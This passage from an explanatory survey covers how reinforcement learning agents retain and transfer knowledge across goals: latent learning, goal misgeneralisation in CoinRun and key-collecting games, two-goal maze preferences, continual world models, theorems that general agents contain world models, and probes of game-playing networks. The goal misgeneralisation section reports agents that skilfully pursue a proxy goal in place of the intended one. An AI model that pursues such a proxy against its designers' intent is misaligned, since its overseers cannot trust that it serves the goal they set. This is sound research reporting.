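The failure also isn't universal. When Lampinen and colleagues generated facts about categories such as birds and eagles, a model without retrieval often inferred missing facts from what similar things had in common. They also cite a study in which a language model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to reply as Latent's AI, the model could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues say that simple associations may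 explain this result and that success rates in such studies are usually low. They don't settle exactly when models will fail and when they will succeed.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

These failures can produce the same behavior but need different remedies. In the building with the porch, an agent that goes left for an apple worth 1 may have an outdated value estimate, a model that assumes it will act as it used to, or a memory filled mostly with apples that were worth more. If it has only trained to fetch apples, it may also have seen the water but be unable to use what it saw.

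| Cause | What is wrong in the building | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Out-of-date value | The hall's value still assumes an apple worth 4 | Recomputing values for places the agent isn't visiting |
| Model tied to a policy | "Right" seems to lead back to the hall | Predicting one action at a time, or storing predictions for several policies |
| Interference or forgetting in memory | The predicted reward mixes old and new apples, or the water is forgotten | Local forgetting, or a separate reward predictor for each region |
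| Knowledge tied to the task cue | The agent has seen the water but can't act on "fetch water" | Retrieving the relevant episode, or training on other possible goals |

Fixing one cause of failure can leave the others in place. Local forgetting was enough for DreamerV2 because its imagined trajectories include places it isn't currently visiting. It might help MuZero less, if Wan and colleagues are right that MuZero's value estimates go out of date in states it doesn't visit. It doesn't apply to the current-state planner, which had no replay buffer.

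When rewards change, retrieving an old episode in which the apple was worth 4 into the agent's context is as misleading as keeping it in the replay buffer, unless the agent can tell that the episode is out of date. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem because only the goal changed between training and test in their mazes.

A designer can also prepare for other goals during training, for example by having the agent practise imagined routes to objects it passes. The agent then doesn't have to search for the right episode later, but the designer has to guess which objects will matter, whereas with retrieval that choice can wait until the new goal arrives. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two approaches to complement each other, as they seem to in animals. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering particular events, impaired latent learning in some experiments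 with rats but not in others. Rats therefore probably have more than one way to use what they learned before they needed it.

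## What is left of an old goal after training on a new one?

An agent can score badly on a new goal because it no longer acts sensibly, or because it skilfully pursues something else. After the reward moves to the water in the four-room building, one agent might walk into walls while another goes straight to the apple room. Both get the same score because neither reaches the water. But the second agent can still find its way around, and its choice of room is evidence of what it aims for after training.

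### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

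"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other. An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the gap.

A little variety in the coin's position during training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when the coin was in a random place in 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle a coin placed anywhere.

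Langosco and colleagues found that an agent's value function had learned a different goal from its policy. The value function gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the end wall passable, the value was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. A researcher who inferred this agent's goal from its value function would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

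Something that is only useful as a means can also become a goal. In another of their games, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion for goal misgeneralisation. They compare the average probability of the agent's path for agents with various possible goals with its average probability for policies that have no goal. The criterion is met if the path is more probable for the agents with goals but earns little reward. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this method, while one that got stuck when it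 started somewhere new had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Two goals in a row

The CoinRun agents trained with only one reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) changed the goal during training and examined what their agents kept of the first goal.

The agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes, which they saw as images. Each maze contained a goal object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each earlier step gave a reward of −0.1. The agents trained with PPO, a model-free method, for 3 million steps per goal.

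Brown and Young trained one agent for each of the 12 possible goal objects. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 agents trained twice and 108 agents in all. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so the results should be symmetrical. For a later analysis, they added agents whose mazes had also contained a distractor object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

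To measure preferences, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

The agents could have behaved erratically in these mazes, since training never required them to choose between two goals. Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

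P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. With near-ties excluded, 89.73% of these predictions were correct.

They then averaged the scores over all objects that shared a feature, such as all the red ones, and found several patterns:

- Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.
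- Values from the first stage persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with one that trained only on the red cross.
- If both goals shared a feature, its value grew and the agent learned less about the new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.
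- If the goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. If they shared none, order had no strong effect.

Agents don't always prefer shape to colour. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. One of Brown and Young's own agents, trained on a red diamond, also valued red more than diamonds. Which feature an agent prefers seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes.

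### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's explanation, which they call latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with 10 numbers, one for each colour and shape. These numbers form a vector w, and an object's value to the agent is

v = φ · S w

where φ marks the object's colour and shape with 1s and everything else with 0s. The matrix S controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the value of another.

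The model simulates training by adjusting w to increase

J = p + τ · h(p), with p = 1 / (1 + e^−v)

Here p is the probability of reaching the goal when it is the only object. The entropy h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so the second term rewards some randomness. The slope of J with respect to v is (1 − τv) · p(1 − p), which is 0 when v = 1/τ. Training therefore raises the goal's value only as far as 1/τ. With Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698, this limit is 1.43, where p is about 81%.

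The calculation is simple if we ignore the effects of features on one another, start all values at 0 and let each stage run until the values stop changing. Each feature then has one learning rate, and the object's two features share the rise in its value in proportion to their rates:

change in a feature's value = (1/τ − v) · (its rate) / (sum of both rates)

The fitted rates are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 8.9 for crosses. Training on the red diamond gives red 1.43 × 4.5/8 = 0.80 and diamonds the remaining 0.63. If the goal then changes to a red cross, the cross already has a value of 0.80 because it is red. The remaining 0.63 must be learned, and red gets 0.21 of it and crosses get 0.42.

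| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

This reproduces the main findings that red gains value, crosses stay low in value when they come second, and diamonds keep their value after the goal changes. The result for crosses resembles what psychologists call "blocking", where an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

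In this simplified version, the old goal ends up worth more than the new one. After training on the red diamond and then the red cross, the diamond is worth 1.01 + 0.63 = 1.64 and the cross 1.43. Nothing in the second stage lowers the diamond's value, because the agent never meets a diamond there and so never loses time by going to one.

The full model has 57 fitted numbers, which all the agents share. The table compares it with simpler versions. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. The last column covers only episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects, and leaves out near-ties.

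| Model | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 79.0% |
| Ignores the order of goals | 0.153 | 0.202 | 78.6% |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 | 71.7% |
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 | No prediction |

The full model's accuracy was 87.7% when predictions also covered episodes in which the agent reached neither object. When fitted only to agents with a single goal, the model still predicted the preferences of two-stage agents fairly well, so its account of what happens when the goal changes does more than summarize the two-stage data.

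The last goal alone predicts much of the behaviour, and including the earlier goal adds about seven percentage points. Knowing the order of the two goals adds less than one point, even though order clearly matters for some pairs. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not fully capture order effects. The model could also be more accurate overall, since scores fitted directly to each agent's choices have an error of 0.092.

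### Valued features without a known world model

These results are good evidence that, in this setting, a new goal doesn't simply replace the old one. The agents' preferences also extended to objects they had never trained on, which is easier to explain if value attaches to colours and shapes rather than to whole objects. An agent that has learned to fetch red apples might therefore be drawn to a red bucket when it is supposed to fetch water.

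But the results don't establish whether the agents had a world model. Each agent had a network that turned an image into an action and a value estimate, with no separate part for predicting the results of actions. The agents could reach new objects in new mazes, so their navigation skill wasn't tied to one object. That skill could come from an internal model of the maze, or from learned rules for moving towards anything that looks like a goal. The agents may also have treated a red diamond and a red cross alike because they could barely distinguish objects only 16 pixels wide. These explanations can't be separated by looking at the agents' choices alone, which is one reason researchers have also edited activations inside maze agents.

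Brown and Young used one algorithm and one type of network, and trained each agent only once. Their many combinations of goals partly make up for the lack of repeated runs, but an agent that plans, or one with a much longer training history, could behave differently.

### World models trained on a sequence of rewards

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a world model can lose its knowledge of the dynamics after the reward changes, even though that knowledge should remain useful. They trained TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, on a sequence of tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards, and the agent couldn't keep data from earlier tasks. In one environment, four rooms met at a central door, and each task required the agent to reach a point in a different room.

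After each task, the model was accurate only around the current room. The other rooms had not changed, but further training had overwritten what the model had learned about them. An agent with such a model may lose its predictions about the apple room while it learns to fetch water, and have to relearn them if the reward moves back.

Sun and colleagues found that keeping an old world model helped agents on new tasks, but only early in training. The tasks used simulated running robots, which switched, for example, from running backwards to running forwards. After 20 episodes, agents that had kept their world model beat new agents on seven of eight tasks, sometimes by a wide margin (241 to 41 in one case). With longer training, they consistently did worse than new agents. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a loss of plasticity, meaning that earlier training had made the network less able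 to learn.

The DRAGO method reduces forgetting without storing old data. A generative network produces states and actions like those from earlier tasks, and a frozen copy of the old world model predicts what follows. The new model trains on these predictions along with its current experience. A second policy earns an extra reward for visiting places that the old model predicts well and the new one predicts badly. This reward can also lead the agent to the routes between rooms. DRAGO did best on six of the eight tasks after 20 episodes, although a new agent beat it on one task with longer training.

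DRAGO also starts each task with new reward, value and policy networks and keeps only the dynamics model. Errors in the reward or value don't change that model, as they do in the original TD-MPC. This keeps knowledge of the world and discards the old goal. But part of DRAGO's advantage may come from this separation rather than from rehearsing old experience, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

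Changing which experience the agent stores can also reduce forgetting. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) trained DreamerV3 on six Atari games in sequence. With an ordinary buffer of about 524,000 observations, the agent badly forgot earlier games. Splitting the same memory equally between recent experience and a random sample of everything the agent had seen reduced forgetting nearly twentyfold, but the agent learned new games more slowly. All the methods forgot less on variants of CoinRun, which share much of their structure with one another.

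These tests are weaker evidence about the effect of changing only the goal, because Atari games differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards. The games also look different, so one network can learn the right rewards for all of them. If the reward changes within a single building, a buffer that preserves old experience would also preserve the outdated reward, which is the problem local forgetting was designed to solve.

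An old policy can help an agent learn a new task even when the policy's original goal no longer matters. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes an experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues in which agents explored each new task with policies from earlier tasks instead of at random. This improved learning on average, although the benefit varied between pairs of tasks. For example, an agent that learned to fetch water from a storeroom might find a new goal beyond that room sooner because its old policy already takes it to the room.

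### Learning without rewards while the world changes

The same paper argues that researchers rarely test whether an agent can keep learning things its current reward doesn't require while also revising what it already knows. In most studies of reward-free learning, the agent explores without a task reward until the experimenters end this phase and supply one, while the dynamics stay the same. Some studies, such as those by Sun et al. and Alyahya et al., use a sequence of tasks but don't test whether an agent can correct only what has changed and keep the rest.

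The Continual-Dreamer agent comes closer because it combines a curiosity reward with selective replay across several tasks. However, it also receives the task reward throughout, and its experiments didn't test whether what it learned from curiosity helped with later goals. The paper reviews only some methods, so a more complete test may exist elsewhere.

It also points out that fast learning after a reward appears isn't enough to show that earlier reward-free learning helped, since the agent may simply learn quickly from rewards. Showing that it helped requires a comparison with a similar agent that lacked the relevant experience. In the building, both agents could fetch apples for the same length of time, but only one would ever find the storeroom door unlocked. If water then became valuable without any announcement, and the agent that had been through the door adapted sooner, it would probably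 be using knowledge it had never needed to fetch apples.

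## Must an agent that can pursue many goals contain a goal-independent model?

An agent that pursues one goal well may have learned little that would help with another, but it is harder to see how an agent could do well at thousands of goals in the same environment without knowing what its actions lead to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the opposite view in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent is good enough at a broad class of goals, anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can work out the environment's dynamics.

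### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its dynamics don't change over time, and the agent can see which state it is in. Every state must also be reachable from every other. The four-room building fails this condition because episodes end in the apple room and the water room, so suppose the agent can now walk back to the hall from both.

The agent is given goals instead of a reward function. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal puts several of these in order, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. A composite goal consists of several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

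The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that always makes the same choice for the same goal and history. It doesn't have to be perfect. For every composite goal of depth up to n, it must satisfy

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) · (best possible probability of success)

With δ = 0.2, for example, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible agent. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture. It states that the policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

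|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle deeper goals. For any δ below 1, the error approaches 0 as the goal depth n grows, so even an agent that often fails must encode accurate dynamics if it can handle deep enough goals.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the storeroom door sticks, so "open" leads to the water room with some probability p and otherwise leaves the agent in the storeroom. An observer who wants to know p puts the agent in the hall and gives it a composite goal with two options:

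- Go left first, then try the door ten times and get through at most k times.
- Go right first, then try the door ten times and get through more than k times.

The agent's first action commits it to one option. It has unlimited time to return to the storeroom between attempts, so if it plays well, it can fail only because of the door. The first option therefore succeeds with the binomial probability of at most k successes in ten attempts, and the second with the probability of more than k.

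The observer starts with a small k and raises it one step at a time. The first option becomes easier and the second harder, until the agent switches from going right to going left. With p = 0.8, the probabilities around this point are as follows:

| k | Left: at most k successes | Right: more than k successes | Best first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 12.1% | 87.9% | Right |
| 7 | 32.2% | 67.8% | Right |
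| 8 | 62.4% | 37.6% | Left |
| 9 | 89.3% | 10.7% | Left |

The best agent switches at k = 8, so the observer estimates p as 8/10 = 0.8. The switch happens at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average, 10p. An agent in a building where p is 0.77 would also switch at 8, so the observer would need more attempts to tell the two buildings apart.

A less reliable agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, it can choose any option that is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. At k = 8 it can still go right, because 37.6% is more than half of 62.4%, but at k = 9 it has to go left. So it switches at 8 or 9, and the estimate is 0.8 or 0.9.

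Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for trying the door and one for the result. Counting the first action, ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.13 for a perfect agent and 0.18 for one with δ = 0.5. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the second agent would have to handle goals with 3,200 attempts.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the full dynamics. Rare outcomes are the hardest to recover. If the door opened one time in a hundred, there would be a 90% chance that all ten attempts failed, so the best agent would go left for every k, just as it would if the door never opened. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that have limited goals or sometimes fail may not need to learn such rare transitions.

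### Agents with immediate goals or only one goal

At depth 1, the bound divides by zero, so it guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues prove that no better bound exists for agents whose goals concern only the result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If two doors lead to the water equally often, either choice is optimal, whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.9.

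The theorem concerns each probability by itself. The agent's choice of one door over another still shows that the first is at least as likely to lead to the water. But this ranking isn't enough to calculate how often a plan with several steps would succeed.

Neither theorem applies to an agent trained on one long-term objective. Such an agent can plan perfectly to get apples, however far ahead it looks, without knowing whether the storeroom door leads to water or a pit.

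Even a policy for one goal carries some information about the environment. The essay *how much information does an optimal policy contain about* calculates how much, assuming that all dynamics are equally likely beforehand. For almost any reward function over states, the optimal policy carries log₂ A bits per state, where A is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits in total. Specifying the dynamics exactly would take infinitely many bits, since they consist of 100 probability distributions, one for each combination of state and action.

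### Extracting a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a random environment of this size, where each action had at most five possible outcomes, using a simpler procedure in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the sticking door, the probability of ten successes in a row is 10.7%, while the probability of one failure is 20% and of two in a row is 4%. The best agent therefore chooses the failures if the goal requires one, and the successes if it requires two. The observer places the break-even point halfway between one and two failures and solves p¹⁰ = (1 − p)^1.5, which gives an estimated success probability p of 0.79.

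The agents learned about the environment from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities across ten agents for each amount of experience.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

An action's possible outcomes have an average probability of at least 0.2, so an error of 0.155 is large and one of 0.031 is fairly small. Deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error, probably because the remaining error came from what the agents had got wrong. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well when the agents' average failure rate on deep goals was low.

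However, these agents chose by consulting an explicit learned model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent has, but it doesn't test whether model-free agents acquire one.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides some evidence that such an agent does contain a goal-independent model. It extracts dynamics from the action values of model-free, goal-conditioned agents. Through the Bellman equation, values for many goals constrain the same transition probabilities in many ways. The paper's guarantee for continuous environments requires infinitely many goals, but its agents for a simulated arm were trained on only four. The models extracted from agents with higher returns were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and error.

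The paper also trained new policies in the extracted models and tested them on unseen goals. The new policies' returns had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the original agents. This suggests that values for a few goals can carry information useful for others. But the agents had networks of different sizes, and larger networks may have improved both sets of returns. The result also doesn't establish that the original agents could pursue the unseen goals, because the new policies needed further training.

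### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem requires a deterministic agent that sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements, but a randomising agent must have δ below 1/2. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two options always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door.

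When δ is smaller, the agent has to favour the better of the two options wherever the gap between them is wide. The observer looks for the last k at which the agent is at least as likely to go right as left. In Cifuentes's example, with p = 0.35, 20 attempts and δ = 0.2, that k can be 5, 6 or 7, giving estimates of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. The guarantee is also weaker. For ten attempts at the sticking door and δ = 0.1, the maximum error rises from 0.13 to 0.32.

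Cifuentes describes the result for hidden states as counterintuitive because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind agent that moves at random will eventually try the door ten times, and each attempt still succeeds with probability p. Because the goals set no time limit, this agent does as well as one that can see, if its first action commits it to the better option. To choose that option, it needs to know p but not where it is.

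This works only because the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to observations and every state looked the same, the best policy wouldn't depend on the dynamics, so the observer couldn't recover the dynamics from it. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The choice between at most k and more than k successes in ten attempts covers all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, while a choice between two runs, like the one in the experiments, covers only two. With choices between two runs, the error still shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, at least for δ below 1/2.

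### Partial models of what an agent can do

An agent may be reliable with some actions and not with others. Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the theorem that covers only the state-action pairs in the agent's affordance set. The goals share the same dynamics. The agent may do badly on some of them, but for a randomly drawn goal, there is at most a δ chance that the agent's probability of success is more than ζ below the best possible.

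The observer again varies k, but some of the agent's choices may now be mistakes. The observer therefore picks the switching point that disagrees with the fewest choices. For n attempts and any margin ε above 0, the estimate satisfies

Pr( |P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ)

with φ = ½ · √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√( δ(1 − δ) ). With 400 attempts, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.028. If the margin is 0.02, the chance of an error above 0.048 is less than 1 in 100.

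This calculation assumes that the agent's failures on different goals are independent, which is doubtful. An agent that wrongly believes the door opens half the time would switch at k = 5 instead of 8, so it would choose wrongly at 5, 6 and 7. Mistaken beliefs tend to cause runs of errors like this, which the bound doesn't account for.

Khetarpal and colleagues present the theorem as a result about agents that achieve task-agnostic intents given in language, but the proof uses formally specified sequences of goals and doesn't depend on language. The theorem applies to a robot that follows spoken instructions only if the robot can also reliably carry out long, precise sequences. The paper's block-moving experiments measured search and didn't extract a model from a policy.

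The theorem also doesn't cover actions outside the affordance set. If the set doesn't include opening the storeroom door, the agent may know nothing about where the door leads. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises a related problem. Methods that learn dynamics from data typically fit one global model without identifying which transitions an agent's behaviour constrains.

### Does the agent use the model it contains?

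In these theorems, "contain" means only that the policy encodes a model. Richens and colleagues state that they do not prove that the agent plans with it. An agent could in principle be an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. The door's probability, 0.8, would appear nowhere in the table, but an observer could find it by looking for the k at which the first action changes from right to left.

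One reply is that such a table would be impractical because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A network of realistic size would have to compute its choices from something more compact, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. But this argument goes beyond the theorem, and Cifuentes's result weakens it. The number of goals his proof requires for each transition grows only linearly with n, so a modest table could cover them.

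The essay on optimal policies conjectures that information in an agent's actions must also be present in whatever produces them, but concedes that this falls far short of showing that the agent has an internal structure worth calling a world model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that their theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, because an agent can't avoid learning a model. This conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. A designer may prefer model-free training because it takes fewer resources to reach the same policy, even if that policy then encodes the dynamics. Brooks could accept the theorem and still deny that the agent needs an explicit representation.

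Critics can also object to the goals. The essay notes that they require repeating the same transition many times, and considers maximising a reward more conventional. Cifuentes observes that the agent doesn't need to move intelligently to achieve them, only to work out which option is more likely to succeed. Setting these goals is therefore close to asking the agent for the transition's probability, which makes it less surprising that good answers reveal it. Richens and colleagues expect other sets of tasks to be sufficient too, but leave finding them to future work. They also argue that assuming competence is easier to defend than assuming a world model, because researchers can measure competence.

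The dynamics encoded in the policy may not help the agent with goals outside the class. If they are accurate, a separate planner could use them to compute a good policy for any well-defined objective, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent can do the same. The theorem covers goals that involve reaching states in order, but not staying away from a state forever, so an agent could meet every condition and still walk into the water room when its goal is never to enter it. Lampinen and colleagues found a comparable gap in agents that often couldn't find an object they had already passed when it became the goal.

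An agent may also have an accurate model but plan so badly that it fails too often for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues note that methods that read a network's activations might still find the model.

Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than adapting to a new goal. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts to a large enough range of changed environments must have learned a causal model. Suppose a lamp in the storeroom comes on whenever the door unlocks. To pursue any goal in the unchanged building, the agent needs to know only that the two events happen together. If someone removes the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp controls the lock or the reverse.

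## What have probes and interventions found inside trained networks?

A policy can encode the dynamics of its environment even if the agent never plans with them. Researchers can also examine an agent's network directly to find out what the agent stores and uses. A probe is a small predictor trained to read a property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict from the latent state of the agent in the four-room building whether the storeroom door leads to water or to a pit, the latent state contains that information. An intervention changes the activations to test whether behaviour changes accordingly. If a researcher edits the latent state until the probe outputs "pit", and an agent sent to fetch water then avoids the storeroom, the agent was probably using that information.

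Even a successful probe needs interpreting. An agent that is fetching water may encode a fact about what can happen (the door leads to water), a plan (it is about to open the door), or a goal-relative value (opening the door is worth 1). If the agent opens doors exactly when there is water behind them, a probe for any one of these may succeed by reading one of the others.

### What a language model keeps while it plans

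In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024), Li, Cao and Cheung designed a text task that separates these kinds of knowledge. A language model reads a description of a row of containers and their contents, such as a bucket holding a car and a key, along with a target arrangement. It then lists the actions for reaching that arrangement, carried out by an agent that can step left or right, pick up an object from the adjacent container, or put one down. Each problem takes two to six actions.

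The probes tested for four levels of detail. The first, the complete state, includes everything in the description, even the containers' names, which don't affect what happens. The second keeps only what is needed to predict future states and rewards, the same condition as bisimulation. The third keeps only what determines the value of every action, and the fourth keeps only what determines the best next action.

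The models included Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached the target arrangement in 3% of the tests with two worked examples in its prompt, and in 88% after fine-tuning on 10,000 problems. The probes read the hidden state from which the model predicts the next word. The table gives their scores for this model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

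| What the probe had to read | What it is needed for | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names of the containers | Neither prediction nor action | 21 | 18 |
| Where each object is | Predicting what follows | 4 | 8 |
| Where each object should be | Predicting rewards | 11 | 11 |
| The agent's position | Prediction and action values | 17 | 98 |
| What the agent is holding | Prediction and action values | 32 | 29 |
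| Objects in the nearby container | Action values | 44 | 91 |
| Containers still to visit | Action values | 0 | 59 |
| Next object to move | Action values and the best action | 12 | 80 |
| Direction of that object | The best action | 18 | 92 |

Fine-tuning mainly strengthened the model's representation of what it needed to reach its goal. Decoding accuracy stayed close to chance for the locations of all the objects, which the model needs to predict the effects of arbitrary actions. The same pattern appeared in the other fine-tuned models and in a version of the task with rooms arranged in a grid. Larger pretrained models showed the same tendency without fine-tuning, though less strongly.

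Yet the fine-tuned model still represented the affordances within reach as well as values, though it left out the more distant ones. The probe's score for the objects the agent can pick up now, those in the nearby container, rose from 44 to 91.

A second experiment shows how a new task can add an affordance. In the original task, the objects' colours don't matter. In a variant, the agent also has to paint objects, and it can't paint an object its current colour. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 on each task and probed for whether a nearby object lacked a given colour, which determines whether the agent can paint it that colour. The score was 0 for the original task and 38 for the variant. When they probed for the colours of objects in general, the scores were 0 and 2.

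More varied behaviour in the training data didn't help. When Llama 3 was fine-tuned on solutions with random detours, its average score for facts needed to predict what follows fell slightly, from 31 to 27. The model learned only to imitate the actions, and varied data might have helped if it had also learned to predict where each detour led.

The missing facts were still present elsewhere in the network. When the probe read the activations at the words naming an object, rather than at the point of decision, it recovered the object's location with a score of 96. The model could therefore return to the description for each decision and extract what it needed. This makes the low scores less worrying for transfer, because a language model given a new goal along with the old description may still be able to find what the new goal requires, whereas an agent that has only its compressed latent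 state can't.

Li and colleagues didn't edit any activations, and they acknowledge that probes don't establish whether the model uses the information the probes decode. The target arrangement differed from problem to problem, but the kind of goal was always the same. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

### Legal moves and good moves

Board games separate possible actions from good ones more cleanly, because the rules determine which moves are legal regardless of whether they help a player win. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published experiments with small transformers trained to predict the next move in Othello from the earlier moves. They trained one network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its best possible prediction was the set of legal moves, so training encouraged it to learn affordances but gave it no information about which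 moves win.

The network was never given a board as input, yet nonlinear probes could read the state of each of the 64 squares with an error below 2%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes have an error below 10% if they label each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. When Kenneth Li's team edited the activations to change a disc's colour, the predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that can't occur in a real game, which is good evidence that the network computes legal moves from a stored board.

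An Othello network trained on about 140,000 championship games did worse than the one trained on random games. The best probe misread about 9% of its board squares, and about 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% for the random-game network. But the random-game network had about 140 times as many games to learn from, so this doesn't mean that expert play teaches less about the board. The random-game network's predictions seemed to depend mostly on the discs that made a move legal, while the championship network's seemed to depend on a wider set of discs. That would make sense if the championship network also had to judge which legal move an expert would prefer. Neither network received a reward for winning, though, so neither had to learn the value of a position.

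Li, Cao and Cheung offer a more modest interpretation of the Othello result. Knowing all the legal moves in a position is enough to work out most of the board. A network that predicts legal moves therefore needs nearly the complete board state for its task, so a successful probe can't show that the network learned more about the world than the task required. The network trained on random games represented possible moves because its task was to predict them.

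In chess, the quality of play varies while the rules stay fixed. Adam Karvonen (2024) trained a language model on the moves of human games, then read and edited its internal board in much the same way. He also found a direction in its activations that corresponded to the players' skill. Adding this direction raised the model's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6. Knowledge of the rules and quality of play were therefore separable enough to edit one at a time. However, the model estimated the players' skill because it helps to predict their next moves, and this estimate is different from the value of a particular move.

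Affordances can also serve as a measure of how well a model tracks the board, without access to its activations. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of a chess game and asked it to write out the resulting position. They scored this position by the moves it allows. If S is the true position and S̃ the predicted one, their precision at depth m is

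p_m = Pr( a random sequence of m legal moves from S̃ is also legal from S )

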